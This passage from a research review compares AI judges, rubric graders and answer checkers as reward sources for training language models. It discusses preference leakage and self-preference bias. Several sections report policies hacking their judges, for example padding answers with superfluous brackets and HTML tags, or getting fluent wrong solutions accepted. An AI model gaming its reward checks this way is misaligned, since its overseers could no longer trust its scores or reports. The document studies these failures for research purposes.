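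Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, while the training judge's score was highest at or near the end of training. The check can help a team decide when to stop training, but it can't show whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones.

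### An evaluator from one judge's family

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small Qwen policies with rubrics, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B evaluated the results, so the evaluator came from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B but not the Qwen judge.

The researchers also varied how the judges gave their verdicts. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for both policies on four medical and scientific tests.

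| What the training judge wrote | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A critique, then true or false | 0.341 | 0.352 |
| A critique, then a rating from 0 to 10 | 0.344 | 0.363 |
| Only true or false | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| True or false, then a critique | 0.359 | 0.353 |

In the first two rows, the policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B did better. This could be because GPT-OSS-20B is related to the evaluator, but it is also the larger and more capable judge. In the last row, the policies trained with the Qwen judge were slightly ahead. A large family bias would probably have favored GPT-OSS-20B in every row, so any bias was either small or hidden by other effects. A team could find out which by having a model from a third family grade the same policies.

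The overlap also affects how Zhang and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy. They took the majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the right answer, so two of the three votes came from OpenAI models. A mistake that both models made would have counted as correct.

### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favors models trained on related data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B to imitate each set of answers, and had the three teachers judge the resulting students against one another.

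Their leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both students' teachers. Suppose each of two students wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the score is 20%.

| Teachers compared | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
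| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama show that the two judges gave similar verdicts on each other's students. They do not prove that the judges are unbiased, because the verdicts would also be similar if both judges favored the same style. Using one to check the other could then miss this shared bias, even though they come from different developers.

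The researchers also varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Passing the judge's preferences through an intermediate model hardly weakened them. Overlap through training data had at least twice the effect of belonging to the same model series. It is also harder to detect, because developers often do not disclose which models wrote their training data.

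The training method also matters in comparisons of reward sources. The score was 5.2% when the students trained with DPO on pairs that the judge had labeled, and 23.6% when they imitated the judge's answers. A related evaluator therefore helps an arm that imitates the judge's answers more than it helps an arm that learns only from the judge's labels, at least with fixed pairs of answers. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, long training against a judge led to far larger errors.

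Style explains only part of the leakage. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their characteristic style but keep the content, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

The judges' accuracy at recognizing their students' answers was close to chance. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student out of three 82% of the time. A team therefore can't rule out leakage by asking the judge whether an answer looks familiar.

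### Self-preference and real quality

AI judges also tend to favor their own answers, a pattern called self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models did not show less self-preference and sometimes showed more.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so self-preference is not necessarily a bias. If a strong model prefers its answers to a weak model's 80% of the time, and experts would too, the judge is right. Similarly, a policy trained with that judge may score highly with a related evaluator because it really improved, and discarding the score would hide the improvement. To separate bias from quality, researchers need another way to tell which answer is better.

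People can provide that standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch AI holds the models to the standard it expects of its employees, and none of the six met it. If one of these models rated its own output above an employee's work that met the standard, higher quality could not explain the rating.

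Li and colleagues also used human judgments, to test how GPT-4 judged answers from models that had learned from it. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. An inaccurate but impartial judge would make both mistakes equally often. For GPT-4, the difference was 17.8 percentage points. Changing the judge's prompt did not reduce it, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

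Other researchers use AI judges as the standard. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) calls a judge's preference for its own summary legitimate if a group of gold judges agrees with it and illegitimate if they prefer the other summary. It leaves out pairs where the judge's choice changes with the order of the summaries. This method depends on the gold judges not sharing the judge's biases, since a preference caused by a shared bias would count as legitimate. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) avoids this problem by using tasks with known answers, and finds that harmful self-preference decreases when judges reason at length before deciding.

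A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. When a model answers a question wrongly, it may be unable to tell which of two answers to that question is right. It will then choose its own wrong answer fairly often by guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this with a control group of matched outputs. Suppose a judge wrongly chooses its own answer 40% of the time, but in comparable cases wrongly chooses another model's answer 36% of the time. Only the 4-point difference is evidence that the judge favors itself.

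The paper repeated experiments from four well-known studies of self-preference. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the effect, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though some self-preference remained. These results are good reason to doubt high estimates of how much judges favor their own answers. They are less reassuring about a policy trained against a judge, because training pushes it toward answers the judge overrates, whether or not they resemble the judge's own.

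### Human checks of judge-scored gains

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges and people as evaluators of the same policy. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a reward that combined scores from an AI judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with automatic checks of requirements such as length. Four AI judges and three people then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 150 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The people were not experts, and their judgments were not used in training.

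The last column of the table counts each tie as half a win.

| Evaluator | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins plus half of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.0% | 23.3% | 14.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7% | 26.7% | 14.7% | 72.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 56.7% | 26.7% | 16.7% | 70.0% |
| Majority of three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% | 71.0% |

The AI judges gave the trained policy a win rate 6 to 11 points higher than people did, but people also recorded fewer losses and many more ties. When ties count as half a win, the human result falls within the range of the AI judges' results, so win rates alone overstate the disagreement. The human judgments therefore confirm the direction of the gain and give little reason to think the AI judges exaggerated it.

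The AI judges' ties are not fully comparable with people's. Each AI judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if it contradicted itself, while each person saw a pair once and could choose a tie directly. Qwen3.5-397B, which is from the same family as the training judge, gave the highest win rate, but it was only three prompts ahead of GPT-5.5. With 150 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the check was too small to detect a modest family bias.

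A small human check can also correct a large evaluation by an AI judge. Suppose the judge compares two arms on 5,000 prompts and the AI arm wins 60%. People then compare the arms on a random 300 of these prompts. On those 300, the AI arm wins 60% according to the judge but 53% according to people. Subtracting this 7-point difference from the full result gives a corrected win rate of 53%.

This correction helps more when people and the judge disagree less often. If there are no ties and they disagree on 10% of the prompts, the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 2.9 for the 300 human judgments alone. If they disagree on 25%, the AI judgments no longer make the estimate more precise, and the team could just as well report the human result.

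The correction applies only to the policies that people checked, because further training can change which answers the judge overrates. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policies improved slowly for at least 700 steps before their gold scores rose sharply. A human check at step 500 could have missed the misleading answers that dominated by the end.

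## AI judges and answer checkers tested on the same problems

When every problem has a known answer, a team can grade the finished policies by counting right answers on the same test, without people or an AI model as graders. It can train copies of one policy on the same problems with the same algorithm and change only the reward. In one arm, an AI judge scores each answer, and in the other, a program compares each answer with a reference answer. This design removes most of the confounds that affect comparisons of preference labels, including differences in the prompts, the age of the labels and the tastes of the evaluators.

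Even on the same problems, an AI judge and an answer checker have different information, because the judge usually lacks the reference answers. A judge given those answers is still not equivalent to a checker. In the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, the policy fooled such a judge by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags.

### Testing a policy with its own training reward

The final test is usually still biased toward the verifier arm, because it applies the same kind of check that rewarded that arm in training. Suppose the checker reads only the number after a certain marker. The policy in the verifier arm gets no reward without the marker, so it keeps writing it. A judge may accept a correct answer in any form, so the policy in the judge arm can drop the marker and lose points on the test for correct answers.

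Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran into this problem. In two runs with an AI judge, the policy mostly stopped writing the marker. Its accuracy was 1% and 6% under a strict check, but showed no loss under a lenient check, which took the last number in the answer if the marker was missing. Wang had already switched to the lenient check after the first eight runs, but it made mistakes too. Of 50 answers from one arm that the judge had accepted and the lenient check had marked wrong, 12 were right.

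A checker can also accept wrong answers, and a test with the same checker then hides the damage. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens for a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. The share of right answers, $C$, and its rate of change are:

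$$C=p(1-q),\qquad \frac{dC}{dt}=(1-q)\frac{dp}{dt}-p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

Training raises $p$, the average reward. Accuracy falls if $q$ rises fast enough for the second term to outweigh the first. For example, if $p$ rises from 60% to 80% while $q$ rises from 10% to 40%, accuracy drops from 54% to 48%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record can reveal the accepted errors. The verifier gives the same rewards whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, so the policy's training and the record of it are also the same. To tell the two cases apart, a team needs information about correctness from outside the verifier, such as a human audit or a stricter set of tests.

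### Eight judges and a correct-answer control

Wang trained two policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The models first learned to imitate 2,000 of the dataset's solutions. Wang then trained them using reinforcement learning with GRPO on the other 5,473 training problems, for 150 to 250 steps and without a KL penalty.

The eight judges came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and the policy's solution, but not the reference answer. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that the final answer was correct. Wang trained 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four random seeds each.

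A correct-answer control used the same recipe, with two seeds per policy, but gave a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It shows whether the policy can learn anything from this recipe when the reward is accurate. If it can't, a lack of progress with an AI judge is not evidence against the judge.

The table shows results on 200 new problems for four of the judges and the control. An answer counted as accepted if the judge's score passed a threshold, which Wang set so that 80% of right answers passed before training.

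| Source of reward | 0.5B policy, accuracy | 0.5B policy, accepted | 1.5B policy, accuracy | 1.5B policy, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | | 61% | |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 68% → 100% | 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 60% → 91% | 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 57% → 91% | 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47% → 58% | 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Correct answers | 32% | | 65% | |

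The judges accepted more and more answers in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded acceptance. Across all 12 combinations, the largest gain in accuracy over its starting value, averaged over seeds, was 3.7 points. Chance probably contributed to that gain, because it was measured at the best of more than 20 checkpoints.

On a larger test of 500 problems, the correct-answer control raised the accuracy of the 1.5B policy by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, but the interval runs from −1.5 to 5.9, so the gain could be chance. The training recipe, which may have been too short, could therefore explain why the smaller policy did not improve with AI judges. But that policy stayed at 32% when Wang rewarded correct answers, so the judges' rewards caused its fall to 9% or 11%.

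The comparison with the best judge is less certain, even for the larger policy. On the 200 shared problems, the policy finished at 65% with correct-answer rewards and 61% with the Qwen2.5 7B judge. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, although part of this error cancels when both policies answer the same problems. Wang also measured the starting policies a second time and got 58% instead of 61% for one and 31% instead of 33% for the other, but did not find the cause. The control also differed from the judge arms in that its rewards were all or nothing, while the judges' were graded. Training without a KL penalty may have made hacking worse than in many real training runs. Ackermann and colleagues found that a penalty prevented most hacking in their experiment.

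Most of the answers that the judges wrongly accepted were ordinary wrong solutions. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B policy worked out each number correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5 7B judge scored the solution 0.82. Wang and an AI assistant read 220 accepted answers that the checker had marked wrong. The first mistake was most often a wrong plan (127 answers) or an arithmetic slip (54).

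### Sharpening

The policies looked much better on training problems than on new ones. With the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on training problems rose from 51% to 74% during training, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

The difference comes from how the policy picks its answers. During training, it samples them according to their probabilities. For the test, Wang used greedy decoding, in which the policy always takes the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer to each problem. If training sharpens the policy, meaning that it makes likely answers even more likely, the sampled answers become more like the greedy one.

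Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and a policy gives that answer in half of its samples and also under greedy decoding. If training raises the probability of 12 to 90%, sampled accuracy on this problem rises by 40 percentage points. Greedy accuracy doesn't change, because the greedy answer was already right.

To test for sharpening, Wang had the policies answer the same new problems with sampling and with greedy decoding after 50 steps. With the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the 1.5B policy had gained 23 points in sampled accuracy but only 3.5 in greedy accuracy (interval −2.4 to 9.4). Most of the sampled gain came from problems the policy already solved with greedy decoding, where sampled accuracy rose from 49% to 79%. Sharpening does not explain the whole gain, because sampled accuracy also rose from 12% to 22% on the problems the policy got wrong with greedy decoding.

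The policies in the correct-answer control had also mostly sharpened after 50 steps, so a rise in sampled accuracy can't be used to tell a good judge from a hacked one. A team that tests its policies with one random answer per problem could report a gain of more than 20 points even if the policy learned very little mathematics from training with the judge. Users who receive sampled answers would benefit from that gain, but the team could have achieved much of it without training by switching to greedy decoding.

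### What the crossed design can separate

Wang designed the main experiment to find out why some judges are fooled sooner and more thoroughly than others. The cause could be the gap in capability between policy and judge, or the quality of the judge itself, whatever the policy. If a researcher tries several judges on one policy, a better judge also means a larger gap, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In a crossed design, the researcher trains more than one policy with each of several judges, so some combinations have similar gaps but different judges.

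To measure how far a policy fools its judge, let $F$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $F_0$ the same share before training. The fooled fraction is:

$$h=\frac{F-F_0}{1-F_0}$$

$h$ is 0 if the judge is no worse than at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. With the 1.5B policy, the Qwen2.5 7B judge went from accepting 22% of wrong answers to 54%, so $h$ was about 0.41.

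In the most informative pair of combinations, the Qwen2.5 3B judge is about six times the size of the 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge is about five times the size of the 1.5B policy. The smaller policy's fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with 90 steps for the larger policy, and leveled off at 0.82 instead of 0.41. If the size gap determined the pace, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long as the larger one to fool its judge. A second pair gave a result in the same direction. Wang had chosen both pairs before running the experiments that completed them.

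The judge's model family mattered as much as its size. When judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters were used to train the 0.5B policy, the fooled fraction leveled off at 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 and 0.85 for OLMo 2.

Across all 12 combinations, Wang compared the final fooled fraction with the judge's AUC before training. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer higher than a random wrong one. The rank correlation was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14), so judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less. The correlation for the gap in capability was −0.30 (interval −0.80 to 0.34).

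These figures do not prove that judge quality is the better explanation, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, so among combinations with the same policy, both measures rank the judges in the same order. Only comparisons between policies can distinguish the two measures, and there were just two policies. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the combinations as independent although many share a judge or a policy. A larger experiment would need additional policies more than additional judges.

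Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many of the problems as the policy did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than the policy they train, where one would expect the gap to matter most.

### A judge that solves the problem first

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) also used GSM8K but had each policy judge its own answers. In the main experiment, Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each training question and accepted or rejected them without seeing the reference answers. DPO then trained it to prefer the accepted answers. On the 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three seeds, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

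Judges from other model families, which were not used in the training, also accepted wrong answers from the policy. The table shows how many each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| One judge from each family, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

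The increase was smallest for Llama, so a judge from another family can reduce the problem. But even when three judges from different families had to agree, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers after training.

Zhou also ran a control with preference pairs based on the reference answers. The judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the policy's accuracy rose by only about 3 points. The judge's labels evidently caused the rise in false acceptances, but they were not the only reason the policy's accuracy stayed flat, because this training method improved it little even with correct labels.

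Zhou lowered the policy's accuracy by making it answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, so that training would have many wrong answers to make more convincing. The judge can accept at most 100% of answers, so acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. The difference reached 74 points in the short format, but was 9 points when the policy reasoned normally and got 84% of its answers right. The main result therefore applies to problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

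When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with three seeds and did not rise with two others.

Zhou then tested two changes to the judge. Telling it to recalculate the answer while checking the policy's solution helped little, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's solution in both cases. A judge that writes down its own answer first accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, and this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself.

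Zhou also trained a policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution and accepted only matching answers. Over three seeds, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers on new problems. The policy's accuracy did not improve, which fits the small gain in the correct-answer control.

A judge that solves the problem first is close to an answer checker that writes its own reference answers. On problems the judge can solve, the contrast between "AI judge" and "verifier" then depends largely on how the team prompts the judge. On harder problems, the judge's reference answers are often wrong. In one test, a judge picked the most convincing of 16 programs for each programming task. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, solving the task first cut the gap between the acceptance rate and the real success rate from 38 to 23 points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge,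 which got most of its own solutions wrong, solving first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points.

### Weak and strong tests for the same programs

Verifiers also accept wrong answers, and the best-controlled study of this effect compares two verifiers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short programming tasks from the MBPP dataset. One arm was rewarded for passing the dataset's original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both arms had the same tasks, settings, number of steps and five random seeds.

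Zhang first had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task. Across all tasks, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This check also predicted which tasks would reward false passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A team could run such a check on any set of tests before spending money on training.

Before training the arms, Zhang registered a rule for interpreting the result. The weak tests would count as nearly harmless if the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 points or more on new tasks. Under this rule, noise makes it harder to conclude that the arms are nearly equal.

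After 400 steps, the arm trained with the strong tests scored 0.20 points higher on 292 new tasks, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75 points. In repetitions with two other model families, the upper limit also stayed below 1.5 points. By contrast, the weak tests gave 8.4 points more reward than the strong ones during training.

Zhang scored both arms on the new tasks with the strong kind of test. This favors the arm trained on strong tests and makes a loss from training on weak tests easier to detect, so Zhang's finding of almost no loss is more convincing. But the strong tests have faults too. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them and confirmed that 48% were wrong. In most of the other cases the extra test was at fault, for example because it gave the program an input that the task did not allow. A faulty test that neither arm can pass can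 hide a difference between them.

The 1.5-point margin was also wide compared with what the policies learned. Both arms improved by only about 2 points on the new tasks, so weak tests could have removed most of the policy's gain and the difference would still have been within the margin. The upper limit of 0.75 is consistent with a loss of about a third of the gain.

The average could also hide damage on particular tasks. On 47 new tasks where the original tests were known to accept wrong programs, the strong-test arm finished 1.6 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on 81 tasks whose tests had no known gaps. Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference reversed in the second model family, so it may be due to chance.

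These errors persisted throughout training, as did the planted errors that did so much harm in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. In Zhang's experiment, however, the share of rewarded programs that failed the strong tests stayed near 15%. When right and wrong programs for a task both passed the weak tests, they earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the wrong ones. Every passing program was wrong in about 12% of the groups that had any passing program. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and training the two other model families for 800 steps did not increase the share of rewarded programs that failed the strong tests.

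One likely reason for the difference is that each gap in Zhang's tests let through particular wrong programs for one task. The planted errors rewarded a word that worked on every problem, and Wang's judges accepted fluent but wrong solutions to many different problems. A policy can learn one habit that earns reward across many problems much more easily than it can learn hundreds of separate mistakes. Zhang's finding therefore supports using imperfect tests for short runs with small models, but it does not show that an AI judge with the same error rate would be equally harmless.

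### Larger judges, harder answers and other subjects

Wang's judges were small and had not been trained to judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, got a much better result with larger ones. They trained Qwen3 1.7B for 100 steps on competition mathematics, changing only the reward between runs. Two judges, based on the same 27-billion-parameter model, estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing the reference answer. One was an ordinary language model, and the other had been further trained to make such decisions.

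| Reward | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5 |
| Specially trained judge | 76.8 |
| Correct answers | 76.9 |

Rewards from the specially trained judge worked as well as rewards based on the correct answers, with an interval for the difference from −1.75 to 1.50 points. Random rewards added almost nothing, so the gain came from information in the rewards. But each arm had only one seed, and a second evaluation of the same saved policy differed from the first by about a point. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the specially trained judge, but training with their ordinary judge also produced a gain of 3.3 points over the starting model.

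During training, the specially trained judge had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.68 to 0.89 for Wang's judges before training. This fits Wang's finding that more accurate judges are fooled less. But the two studies also used different problems, starting models, learning rates and KL penalties, so comparing them can't show that the judge's accuracy caused their results to differ. The specially trained judge was also larger than the policy it trained, and a judge without that advantage might do worse.

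The result was weaker on problems that the policy mostly got wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on 1,758 of these problems and, in the judge arm, also rewarded partly correct solutions. The policy reached 74.1 when trained with the judge and 75.3 when trained with correct answers. The difference could be due to chance, but the judge had become overconfident. It gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being right when only 17% were. In Zhou's experiments, false acceptances were also most common on problems that the policy usually got wrong.

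Answers in school mathematics are unusually easy to check because they are normally single numbers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used answers that are harder to check, such as equations, matrices and sets, which can be written in many equivalent ways that a program may fail to recognize. They trained Qwen3 4B with three checkers that all had the reference answer. One followed fixed rules, one was a small model trained to compare answers, and one was GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows the average score on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks, where the model scored 13.3 before this training.

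| Training problems | Fixed rules | Small checking model | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly numerical answers | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Equations, matrices and similar | 16.3 | 9.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of checker made little difference when answers were numerical, but the rule-based checker lost most of the possible gain when they were complicated. OpenAI's o3 graded some of the benchmarks, which could favor a policy trained with another OpenAI model. However, the gap was just as clear on the 2024 AIME, where answers are whole numbers. The policy trained on complicated answers scored 22.7% there when GPT-OSS-120B was the checker in training, and 5.5% when the rule-based checker was used. A study that uses only school mathematics therefore tests a rule-based checker under the most favorable conditions.

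Aggarwal and colleagues also compared rule-based checking with a 32-billion-parameter judge that didn't need reference answers. Training with the judge produced the better policy, even on problems with easily checked answers. The judge had first been trained on almost 19,000 of the policy's own answers, which GPT-OSS-120B had marked right or wrong. The rule-based arm didn't use these labels, so part of the judge's advantage may come from GPT-OSS-120B.

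Nearly all of these experiments used Qwen policies, and some Qwen models improve on mathematics even with random rewards. For this reason, *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a Llama model in its mathematics experiments. This effect is unlikely to explain Wang's results, because accuracy fell sharply with the weakest judges. It is also unlikely to explain the results of Agnihotri and Kapoor, who included a random-reward arm. The experiments still need to be repeated with other policies.

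Even with the same judge and tasks, a result for one size of policy may not hold for another. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial requests, using AI judges that scored the answers against rubrics. On the hard medical requests, training with a judge called LFM2 24B improved the 8-billion-parameter policy but made the 1.7-billion-parameter policy much worse.

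On such requests, researchers also have no answer key for choosing or testing a judge. Plesner and colleagues measured the training judges' accuracy against three expensive AI models, which also scored the finished policies. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with these models better than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.37 on the medical requests, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. The policy trained with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap model with downloadable weights, scored 0.45. Without known answers, the experiment had no correct-answer control, so it compares the judges with one another but can't show how much better a policy would have become with accurate rewards.

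## What a clean comparison requires and which studies provide it

An experiment that isolates the effect of the reward source has to meet eight requirements:

1. A declared question. Before training, the team says whether it is asking the labels-only or the as-used question, because the two need different budgets and labelers.
2. Common prompts and answers. Every source labels the same answers to the same prompts, because a change of prompts can move a score more than a change of reward.
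3. A stated budget rule. The team says whether it equalizes labels, money or queries, because this choice can decide which arm wins.
4. Labelers of known accuracy. The team measures how often each source is wrong and on which kinds of answer, because repeated errors can do far more harm than random ones.
5. One training recipe with equal tuning. All arms share the algorithm, the form of the reward and the rule for choosing checkpoints, because any of these can favor one arm.
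6. Several seeds. Each arm has at least three training runs, because two runs on the same labels can differ as much as two reward sources do.
7. Control arms. Shuffled rewards show how much the policy gains without any information, and imitating the judge's answers shows whether feedback adds anything to access to a stronger model.
8. An evaluator independent of every arm. Training favors answers that the source of reward overrates, and a related evaluator will overrate them too.

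### Ways to miss a requirement

Stating the question in advance includes stating how the results will be analyzed. Wang looked for a measurement, taken before training, that predicts how thoroughly a policy will fool its judge. On the first eight combinations of policy and judge, the best of eight candidates had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the outcome, compared with 0.76 for the judge's AUC. Wang then fixed this choice and tested it on three new judges, where its predictions had twice the average error of those based on AUC. Three judges are too few to show which measurement is better, but a team that had stopped after the search would have reported only the correlation of 0.95.

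A clean comparison also requires choosing the tasks in advance. Lee and colleagues tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but left it out of their main comparison because neither human nor AI labels clearly improved the policy after adjustment for length. If they had fixed the list of tasks beforehand, the main comparison would have included this result with the other three.

Two arms with the same label budget can train on very different numbers of pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) gave two arms 500 labeled pairs each. One arm trained on those pairs directly. The other used them to fit a small classifier, which then labeled 50,000 more pairs for training, 100 times as many as the first arm had. This is a fair test of the classifier because the paper states how it matched the arms.

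A study that sets its budget in money also has to specify the judge. Plesner and colleagues estimated that grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a ratio of almost 300. They also had two experts check 50 of Opus's verdicts, and neither found a mistake. However, a judge that is wrong 6% of the time would still get all 50 right about once in 20 tries.

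An overall error rate is not enough to describe a labeler. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the untrained model answered correctly. The researchers changed only the verdicts on those 12.

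On questions it had not trained on, the Llama model later refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it had known if the grader had accepted all 12, and 90% if the grader had rejected them. In both cases, it said "I don't know" to only 6 to 8% of questions overall. Two labelers that disagree on 1.6% of the questions can therefore train very different policies, and average scores may not reveal the difference. The team needs to break down both the labelers' errors and the final results by kind of question.

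The form of the reward can matter as much as its source. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards from the same proof checker for a model that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. The model solved 71.0% of new tasks when it got credit only for complete proofs, and 93.5% when it got partial credit for each part of the proof that worked. A team that compared a graded AI judge with a pass-or-fail verifier could find a gap of this size and mistakenly attribute it to the source of the reward.

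*Silence the Judge* (2026) varies both the source of the reward and its scale. It compares GPT-4o as judge, a rule-based checker and its own method, which scores an answer by how closely its representation inside the model resembles those of the policy's other answers. The new method gave continuous scores, while the judge and the checker gave only 0 or 1, and the paper lists this difference as a reason for the method's success. *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains a model to operate computer programs, is a better example of how to specify a training setup. Its arms share the starting model, tasks, number of attempts, algorithm and settings, and differ only in what provides the reward.

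Running several seeds helps only if the team reports the runs that fail. Yue and Vance did six runs on one combination of model and dataset with the answer key as reward, and in four of them the model ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. The main table gives the average of the other two, 55.1 out of 100, and mentions the failures in a note. A policy that always says "I don't know" scores 50, so the average of all six would be about 51.7.

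The same experiment suggests another control arm. Yue and Vance rewarded a model for giving the most common answer among samples it produced before training, and for abstaining when those samples disagreed. This reward used no labels or judge, but on new questions its results were within 0.2 points of the answer key's on average. If another arm only ties with this control, its model has probably learned little more than when to give its most common answer and when to abstain.

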